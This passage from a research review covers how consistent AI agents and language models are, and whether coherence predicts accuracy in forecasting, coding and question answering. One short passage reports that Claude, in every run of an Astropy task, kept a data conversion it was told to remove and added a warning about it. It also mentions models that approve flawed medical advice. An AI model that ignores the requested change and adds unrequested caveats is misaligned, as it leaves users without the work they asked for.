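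Four of the five most consistent agents on GAIA solve about a third of the tasks or fewer. On τ-bench, the two least accurate agents in the table have the highest adjusted consistency scores, and Claude 3 Haiku's is 0.63. So the minimum consistency set by accuracy doesn't explain why weak agents score so high. They may still be consistent for an uninteresting reason, such as always solving the few easy tasks and never the others. The table leaves out the less consistent agents, so it can't show how accuracy and consistency are related across all 15 agents.

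GAIA also has three levels of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model, although one might expect it to be lowest at the middle level, where agents neither always succeed nor always fail. The scoring could produce both patterns. If an agent's success rate drops from 95% to 60% on harder tasks, its consistency score falls from 0.81 to 0.04, but if its success rate drops from 50% to 5%, the score rises from 0 to 0.81. For most models, costs became less predictable on harder tasks.

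### Coding agents that repeat their mistakes

Long coding tasks give an agent many chances to diverge from one run to the next. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents ten times each on 500 SWE-bench tasks and found that identical runs diverge within the first few percent of the text. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement in an agent's success rate takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. A single run can easily rank agents in the wrong order. When Mehta drew one run per question from four agents' attempts at factual questions, the ranking changed 29.3% of the time.

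In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another set of coding tasks, agents' scores were two to three times lower when all three attempts had to succeed than when one success was enough. This drop is large, but it would be much larger if every attempt at every task had the same, independent chance of success. An agent that solved half of the tasks at least once in three attempts would then succeed on 21% of attempts, and it would succeed three times in a row on fewer than 1% of tasks. The real agents must therefore have solved many of the tasks almost every time.

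Failures can be as repeatable as successes. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tested agents on improving software without changing what it does, and one agent based on GPT-4.1 scored zero in all five runs.

More capable agents can also fail in the same way each time. Mehta ran four models on 50 SWE-bench tasks, five times each. Claude was the most consistent, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, the same order as on the factual questions. On the ten tasks Mehta tried first, Claude succeeded in 58% of runs, GPT-5 in 32% and Llama in 4%, so the more consistent of these three models were also more accurate. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found no link between accuracy and a different kind of consistency, whether an agent behaves similarly from one task to the next.

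But in *Consistency Amplifies* (2026), Mehta's study of those first ten tasks, 71% of Claude's failures repeated the same misreading of the task. One task was to remove an unwanted data conversion from Astropy, a software library for astronomers, but in all five runs Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it.

The 71% figure rests on very few cases. Claude failed 21 of its 50 runs, and 71% of those is 15, which would be three tasks misread in all five runs. If so, its error-incoherence on the ten tasks was at most 23%, because another attempt could have avoided only the other six failures. That doesn't fit well with the idea that variance dominates errors on long tasks, although Hägele and colleagues used far more tasks and scored each automatic test separately. A developer who saw Claude produce the same fix five times might well take that as a sign that the fix was right.

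## Do more coherent forecasters forecast better?

Language models whose probabilities are more consistent with one another also tend to forecast better. The link is very strong when consistency is measured against some rules of probability and absent for others, and part of it follows from arithmetic alone.

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues measured the coherence of AI forecasts, but not their accuracy. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, mostly about events too far in the future for anyone to score the answers. The table shows how often each model's answers scored above 0.2 on an inconsistency scale from 0 to 1.

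| Check | What coherence requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | The chances that women will and won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question about banana exports get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100m world record never gets slower from one year to a later one | 42.0% | 16.0% |
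| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more coherent than GPT-3.5 on everything except Bayes' rule, where the test was also strictest. A model fails the negation check if its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to a total more than 20 points away from 100%. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the gap between P(A|B)P(B) and P(B|A)P(A), so a model fails if the gap exceeds 4 points. That may explain the high failure rates, but not why GPT-4 improved so little, since the same threshold applied to both models. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the failures. Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times and found that it accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases.

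These rates are now history. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the best AI forecasters only slightly behind the best humans.

### Incoherence as a bettor's profit

Fluri and colleagues' four scores use different units, so adding or comparing them makes little sense. Paleka and colleagues replaced them with arbitrage profit, the sure gain a bettor could make against a model's probabilities. For example, a bettor could profit from a model that gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, because the two add up to more than 100%.

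1. Treat the probabilities as prices. If the prices never moved, the bettor could repeat a winning set of bets forever, so the calculation uses a market where betting moves the price. Someone who moves an event's price from p to x gains log(x/p) if the event happens and log((1 − x)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Either number can be negative, which means a loss.
2. A 60% chance for the opposite is a 40% chance for the event. The model has therefore priced the same event at both 0.5 and 0.4.
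3. The bettor moves both prices to a single value x. A higher x earns more if the event happens and less if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is largest where the two results are equal, at x ≈ 0.449.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving 0.5 to 0.449 | −0.106 | +0.096 |
| Moving 0.4 to 0.449 | +0.117 | −0.086 |
| Profit | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

For any probability p of an event and q of its opposite, the same steps give

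arbitrage profit = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this is −2 log(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as their threshold, so a model fails a check if a bettor could make at least that much.

The measure penalizes gaps near 0% and 100% more heavily. If a model gives an event 89% and its opposite 1%, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the profit is about 0.057. The first answer implies an 11% chance of the opposite, eleven times the 1% the model gave.

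### Which checks track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues built ten checks of this kind. The conditional check, for example, requires that P(A) × P(B given A) equal P(A and B). A model that gives A a 50% chance, and B a 40% chance if A happens, must give a 20% chance to both happening.

They started from two sets of questions that resolved in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. One had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. They used these to generate 500 groups of related questions for each check. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and ran some of them both with and without written reasoning. They left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B with the basic prompt.

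The table gives the correlation between arbitrage profit and the Brier score. A positive number means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional: A, B given A, both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A, B, both | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
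| A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A or B = A + (B without A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A as an average over B and not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| A + B = both + either | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A, B, either | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure, based on how far the answers fall from those of a coherent forecaster that estimates probabilities by random simulation, gives correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks together. The choice of measure can matter a lot. On the forecasting sites' questions, the correlation for the check that averages over B and not-B is 0.20 under one measure and 0.77 under the other.

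Some checks correlate with accuracy much more strongly than others. One reason is probably that some are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the two conditional checks, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%, and the check that splits "A or B" into two parts, because 50% plus 50% is 100%, not 50%. Those three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

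Many models hedge towards 50% when they are unsure. Hedging makes the negation check easier to pass and usually makes forecasts on easy questions worse, which could produce a negative correlation like the −0.36. This explanation fits the questions from forecasting sites less well, where the conditional checks still have the highest correlations but the check that splits "A or B" has a correlation of only 0.20.

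Compound questions are also hard to write. Paleka and colleagues note that only the newest models could produce resolution criteria that match "A or B". They had another model screen the questions, but any mistakes it missed would weaken the correlations for the checks that use these questions.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, did badly on even the simplest check, negation. It failed on 58% of pairs from the forecasting sites and 52% of pairs from the news. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.07 on the forecasting-site pairs and 0.08 on the news pairs. For comparison, a bettor could make about 0.07 from a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 75% chance.

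### Is coherence only a sign of general ability?

Better models might be both more coherent and more accurate without either quality causing the other, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for questions from the news. Overall arbitrage profit correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.62 and 0.49.

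There are too few forecasters to tell which of the two is the better predictor. Even with twelve unrelated forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.88. The interval for 0.92 would be 0.73 to 0.98, which is much stronger evidence, but 0.92 is the highest of the table's twenty correlations for single checks, so it may be partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the conditional check did well on both sets of questions and both measures. But the same forecasters produced all four results, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

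If general ability explains the correlation, making a model more coherent may not improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts this way with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, but found no reliable gain in accuracy.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports a much stronger correlation. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to forecast a stock's return the next day. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and usually not its name. The next return could fall in four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can combine into 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1", and the models were asked about each event in a separate conversation.

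Paleka and colleagues tested one rule at a time, but Andrews and Sarkar look for the best set of bets across all 14 answers. Let pᵢ be the stated chance of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The arbitrage profit is then the largest possible value of

minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

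The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite, so the prices can stay fixed here. The resulting optimisation problem is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

In one of their examples, a model put the chance of the stock's return being between −1 and 0 at 40.00%, between 0 and 1 at 38.33%, and between −1 and 1 at 81.67%. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 78.33%. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 26.11 cents and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel out, and the bettor keeps the difference of 1.11 cents.

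The profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising the first two probabilities by 1.11 points and lowering the third by the same amount would make them add up, and no smaller set of changes would. A profit of zero means the answers are fully coherent, while answers that pass a list of separate checks may not be.

The models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. The average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. Yet the two rankings were very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91.

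GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, well before several of the models it beat, so the newest and most capable models weren't the most coherent. But all the models ran with their default reasoning settings, and some might do better if they reasoned for longer.

### Why the stock-market correlation is so high

Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, so a forecaster can know little beyond how often each event usually happens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the expected Brier score of a forecaster who always states an event's true base rate, b, as b(1 − b). If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who took all 14 probabilities from that curve would score about 0.205 on average, near the middle of the models' range.

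Accuracy on this test therefore depends mostly on stating the right base rates, and a model whose answers contradict each other can't have them all right. If a bettor can make a profit of 0.2 with three equal bets, the three probabilities must be wrong by at least 20 points on average. This adds at least 0.0086 to the expected Brier score over the 14 events, which is nearly half of the gap between the most and least accurate models.

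Incoherence itself could therefore cause much of the difference in accuracy here. Knowledge of the world matters more on questions about elections or wars, and a model can be coherent without it. The correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that incoherent models give poor probabilities, but weaker evidence that coherent models have more of the knowledge needed to predict events.

Memorization of training data is less of a concern. Several models were trained on text written after the test period of August to December 2025, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. But the models were given dates and returns without the company's name, and their Brier scores are much too close to the bell curve's for many of them to have memorized much.

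### Small changes in how one asks

Andrews and Sarkar also found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when they added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. Such additions could increase the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

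Useful information didn't always make the model more coherent. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but naming the company or adding a news headline made it less coherent. Instructions to count the past returns and start from those proportions also made it much less coherent.

Randomness doesn't explain the model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one conversation. The model could evidently produce coherent probabilities, but it didn't when asked about each event separately. Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompt for only one model, so the ranking of all 15 models might change with another prompt.

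How researchers obtain a model's probabilities can matter as much as the prompt. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. When the researchers took them from the model's next-word predictions, the total was off by an average of 29 points, and the model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the total was off by an average of 12 points, and the model leaned too far towards "yes". A ranking of models by coherence therefore depends partly on how their probabilities were obtained.

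### How well does the link hold up elsewhere?

Both studies compare groups of related models. Ten of the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's study come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Paleka and colleagues counted the same model with different prompts as separate forecasters. If models from one company share strengths and weaknesses, they provide fewer independent comparisons than the same number of unrelated models would.

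Differences in training data also affect accuracy more than coherence. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score than a weaker one if its training data ended earlier. Such differences would usually make the correlation between coherence and accuracy look weaker than it is.

The mix of questions can also change the ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical test in which half the questions are like coin tosses and half are about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who states only base rates scores 0.149. Predicting every rare event perfectly would improve the score only to 0.125, while predicting every coin toss perfectly would improve it to 0.024. A test with many near-even questions therefore rewards different forecasters from a test with many easy ones. Easy questions can also strengthen the link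 between coherence and accuracy, because a model that assigns a high probability to a nearly certain outcome will usually be both right and coherent.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports a similar result for more realistic forecasting. The company tested nine agents that researched each question on a frozen copy of the web, so they couldn't look up the outcome. On 1,430 yes-or-no questions, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the best on both measures, and one built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the worst on both.

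According to FutureSearch, leading agents rarely fail simple logical checks, so it measures whether their forecasts are plausible together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply that any such invasion would almost certainly be of Austria. A reviewing model looks for problems like this and adjusts the forecasts, and the total adjustment is the agent's inconsistency score.

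Spotting that 7% is too high for Austria takes some knowledge of Austria, so the score probably measures accuracy in part. It also depends on a minority of the questions, because most have no related questions for comparison, as FutureSearch says elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't cleanly test whether coherence predicts accuracy.

The link looks weaker in *JevBench* (2026), which tested 21 models that answer with a probability or a choice instead of text. Across all 21, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.64. Among the 14 that work like ordinary language models, accuracy varied only from 82% to 89%, and the three most accurate ranked seventh, tenth and fifteenth of the 21 for coherence. One tiny model was more coherent than a model about twenty times its size, but was right 56% of the time, compared with 82% for the larger model. Coherence seems more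 useful for separating weak models from strong ones than for finding the best of several similar models.

### What human forecasters show

Psychologists asked the same question about people decades ago, and early studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues attribute this to small samples and to coherence scores that let opposite errors cancel out. Someone whose probabilities added up to 110% on one question and 90% on the next would have been scored as perfectly coherent.

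Later studies did find a link between coherence and accuracy. Superforecasters, who were in the top 2% for accuracy in a large forecasting tournament, are more coherent than other forecasters. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduced a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. In three tournaments, scores on the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait measured.

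General intelligence doesn't seem to explain all of this. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* found that Bayesian reasoning and attention to base rates predicted people's accuracy after controlling for traditional intelligence measures. The comparison with MMLU scores is a rough version of the same test for language models, but with far fewer forecasters.

Researchers have also used coherence to decide whose judgment to trust. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked people for several related probabilities on each topic. On one topic, participants gave the chances that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Karvetski and colleagues adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less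 adjustment. Together, the two steps improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 58 student participants and found that the weighting alone reduced the average error by up to 21.4%.

The method also works on a large scale. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a version of it to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people and improved their combined accuracy. But relying on coherence isn't necessarily the best way to combine estimates. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, keeping only the most coherent people worked better than other ways of choosing people by their test results, though a statistical method that ignored individual differences worked better still.

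Collins and colleagues' reanalysis also suggests why coherence helps. Half of the students answered the related questions one after another, and the rest answered them at least 60 questions apart. Weighting by coherence worked better for the second group. When the questions come together, anyone who knows the rules of probability can give consistent answers. When they are far apart, a student who knows that Armstrong was first will still be consistent without trying, but one who is guessing has to remember the earlier numbers. Even then, people who always say 50% or who are certain of something false can be coherent without knowing the answer.

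Coherence on one topic was also a weak predictor of accuracy on the others. It was a better indicator of who knew about the moon landing than of who had good judgment in general.

If this carries over to language models, researchers should ask related questions in separate conversations, as Andrews and Sarkar did when they compared the 15 models. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 events together. If other models are too, coherence measured that way would be very little help in identifying which of them forecasts best.

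## Does consistency show which individual answers are right?

A consistent answer is usually more likely to be right than an inconsistent answer from the same model. How much more likely depends on how often the model's wrong answers are consistent too.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a consistency check passes 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

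| | Pass | Fail | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share right | 88% | 44% | 80% |

A pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 88%, and a failure lowers it to 44%. The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of right answers / pass rate of wrong answers).

In this example, right answers pass the consistency check 90% of the time and wrong answers pass 50% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.8, from 4 to 1 to 7.2 to 1. If wrong answers also passed 90% of the time, a pass would leave the chance that the answer is right at 80%. If wrong answers passed more often than right ones, a pass would lower that chance.

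The model's starting accuracy also matters. On harder questions, where the model is right 40% of the time, passing the same check raises the chance that an answer is right to only 55%. Turning a pass into a probability therefore requires an estimate of the model's accuracy on similar questions.

These pass rates are realistic. In the finance test by Zhang and colleagues, about 93% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones were highly consistent.

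Many studies rate a check by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect check, 0.5 for a useless one and 0.70 for the imaginary check above.

### Using answers to correct each other

Resolving a contradiction between two answers requires a way to decide which one to drop. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives the example of Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

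Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, resolved contradictions by looking at many answers together. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, roughly 12,500 yes-or-no questions on 85 animals and plants. They also collected about 2,600 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A program then searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Each broken rule added its weight to the penalty, and each overruled answer added more the more confident the model had been in it.

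Suppose Macaw assigns 90% confidence to the answer that a poodle is a dog and 60% to the answer that it has no tail, and the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. The penalty is 0.8 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for reversing the first, and 0.6 for reversing the second. The program chooses the smallest penalty, so it changes the second answer to say that a poodle has a tail.

With this correction, the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1 score, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a "yes". Giving Macaw its relevant earlier answers before each new question raised the score further, to 86.6.

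The method worked because Macaw's mistakes were mostly isolated. Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right, and some of the wrong ones were as odd as "a poodle is a bathroom". It also answered yes to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", which can't both be true. Rejecting the first would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the program rejected the second.

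The correction can also make a right answer wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the program reversed that answer because rats have tails, catch mice and share other traits with cats.

Part of the gain in accuracy came from how the facts were labelled. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the facts by hand and derived the other labels using the same implications and exclusions that they gave the program. Making the answers obey those rules would therefore tend to make more of them match the labels.

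*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presented a later method, ConCoRD, that didn't need those rules. It used a second model to estimate whether one answer implied or contradicted another. In the paper's illustration, a model's first choice for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The two answers conflict, so ConCoRD switches to the model's second choice for Afghanistan, Kabul.

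On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914 and a larger version's from 0.855 to 0.931. Using the hand-collected rules instead gave smaller gains, to 0.862 and 0.905, so the improvement doesn't come only from sharing rules with the answer key. ConCoRD also raised accuracy on questions about pictures by 2 to 5 points. But these models are small and old, and current models would make far fewer mistakes on the BeliefBank questions.

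### Newer ways of asking related questions

Several recent methods have the model write its own related questions. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) has a model rewrite its answer using synonyms and antonyms. If the answer is right, the model should accept the synonym versions and reject the antonym versions.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) asks a model for alternatives to its own answer, then asks how confident it is in each one separately. The models' average confidence in these alternatives was high, even though many contradicted the original answer. Repeating a question can miss this problem. A model might answer "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, yet be 80% confident in "Canberra" when someone suggests it.

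*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compared asking related questions with repeating the same question. It splits compound answers, such as "both A and B", into their parts and asks about the positive and negative form of each part. Offering the two forms as a pair of options gave the best overall results on two benchmarks, ahead of repeated sampling and confidence ratings from 0 to 10. But the comparison measured how well small Llama models chose answers, which isn't quite the same as detecting wrong ones.

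Asking related questions helps most when a model knows the parts of an answer but combines them badly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with questions about scientists. For one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B could give both relevant facts when asked for them separately, but it still got some of the combined questions wrong. SelfCheckGPT, a detector based on disagreement between repeated answers, had an AUROC of only 0.59 on this set.

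A detector that compared the answers with the scientists' true profiles scored 0.987. It used the ground truth, so its score isn't evidence of how well a consistency check would do. But the model could supply the relevant facts itself, and comparing its answers with those facts might catch many of the same errors.

### Asking the same question again

Asking the same question repeatedly is the simplest check because it requires no related questions. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times.

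The table shows how often right and wrong answers passed this test, calculated from their results. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, and MedQA consists of medical licensing exam questions. If a model had no consistent answer, its most frequent one counts as its answer. The published percentages are rounded, so the pass rates could be off by a few points.

| Model and test | Average accuracy | Right answers that were consistent | Wrong answers that were consistent | Accuracy of consistent answers |
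| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 59.0% | 70% | 26% | 81% |
| DeepSeek 7B, MMLU-Redux | 48.5% | 84% | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU-Redux | 82.6% | 98% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU-Redux | 80.5% | 99% | 95% | 81% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B, MedQA | 71.7% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| BioMistral 7B, MedQA | 37.1% | 68% | 78% | 34% |

Asking a question repeatedly is a good way to check Llama 3 8B's answers, because its right answers were nearly three times as likely to be consistent as its wrong ones. It is almost useless for Llama 3.3 70B, which repeated nearly all of its answers, right or wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues take the larger models' results as a sign that inconsistency is mostly a problem for small models, but the same results mean that repeating questions reveals very few of the larger models' mistakes.

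These figures come from tests at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A higher temperature makes the check stricter. At 1.0 instead of 0.3, Qwen2.5 72B repeated 93% of its right answers and 59% of its wrong ones, and its consistent answers were right 88% of the time. At the same higher setting, Llama 3 8B's consistent answers were right 94% of the time, but it answered only 11% of questions consistently.

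BioMistral's consistent answers were less accurate than its answers overall. This could happen if a model chooses the same letter whenever it doesn't know the answer. It could also happen if unreadable responses were counted as consistent wrong answers. Llama 1 7B was consistent on 20% of the MedQA questions and got none of those right, although always choosing the same one of five letters should give the right answer about a fifth of the time by chance.

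### Mistakes that survive repetition

Larger models make fewer errors, mainly because they make fewer of the errors that repeating the question would reveal. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's most probable answer with 15 random samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

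Tan and colleagues tested a detector based on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected those errors for agreement across samples.

More worryingly, other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A small classifier that used the model's internal activity fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Adding the internal activity of a second model given the same answer raised the score to 0.87, so another model can supply information that the first one lacks.

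Some self-consistent errors probably come from associations in the training data. For example, a model might name the city where a politician made their career as their birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that agreement between five answers separated true answers from errors not based on such associations fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.84. For errors that were based on them, the AUROC was only 0.62.

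Consistency has the same weakness on medical questions. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested seven open-weight models and found that disagreement revealed arbitrary errors but not confident, reproducible ones. They recommend using disagreement to decide which answers need review, but never to certify that an answer is correct.

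A model can give the same wrong answer even when the prompt is reworded. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that, across 16 models, the scores of error detectors were more closely related to whether an answer stayed the same across prompts than to whether it was correct.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Repetition works best when wrong answers differ from one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures this by calculating the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two of them "15", then four of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 40%.

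Althoubi collected 74,944 answers by running eight model setups eight times on each of 1,171 maths, science and general knowledge problems. Two of the models, Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion weights, can answer with or without written reasoning, so Althoubi could compare each model with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. For the larger model, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% on a set of maths problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA.

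Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong might have been more misleading. To check this, Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Matches were still more common with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

The evidence is good for these two models but narrower than the number of answers suggests, because only half of the answers come from them and both belong to the same family. Althoubi's significance test gives a probability of about one in a thousand that all ten comparisons would come out the same way by chance, but it treats the comparisons as independent, which they aren't.

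Agreement between a model's answers was still a useful sign of correctness with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-weight model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without on the maths set, and 0.81 and 0.87 on the other four benchmarks together, though the gap didn't appear on every benchmark. Reasoning also made it much less common for a model to get a problem wrong in most of its runs. People are therefore usually better off with reasoning on, even though agreement is slightly weaker evidence.

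Multiple-choice tests put a further limit on any check, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of the four-option GPQA questions. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 18% and guessed the rest, so 53% of its right answers were luck. A perfect check would always rank the known answers above the wrong ones, but could do no better than a coin toss with the lucky guesses. Its AUROC would be

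0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.735.

Agreement actually scored 0.605 for this model, which is poor, but less poor than a comparison with a maximum of 1 suggests. The calculation leaves out false beliefs, which a real model will also have.

### Do consistent models make more clinical mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models reproduced more clinical mistakes, but they compared models rather than individual answers. They studied 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, such as triage. For each pair, they measured how often the model agreed with itself on 12 tests, how often it reproduced the known mistakes, and how accurately it answered MedQA questions about the concept. With MedQA accuracy held constant, the odds of a mistake were roughly three times as high at perfect self-agreement as at chance-level self-agreement.

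The sample is effectively smaller than 440, because most of the relevant variation in consistency was between the ten models. The p-value is below one in a million if the analysis treats only results for the same concept as related. It rises to 0.036 if the analysis also treats results from the same model as related.

When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model, the association nearly disappeared, with the coefficient falling from 1.116 to 0.147 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.5 to 0.8). So there is no good evidence that a model makes more of these mistakes on the concepts it applies most consistently, although the interval is too wide to rule this out. This study is therefore not a reason to distrust a particular answer for being consistent.

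MedQA accuracy is also a limited control because the models already averaged 90% on those questions and may differ in other ways, such as how readily they say yes. A model that approves everything it writes will look consistent on many of the tests and may also approve flawed medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

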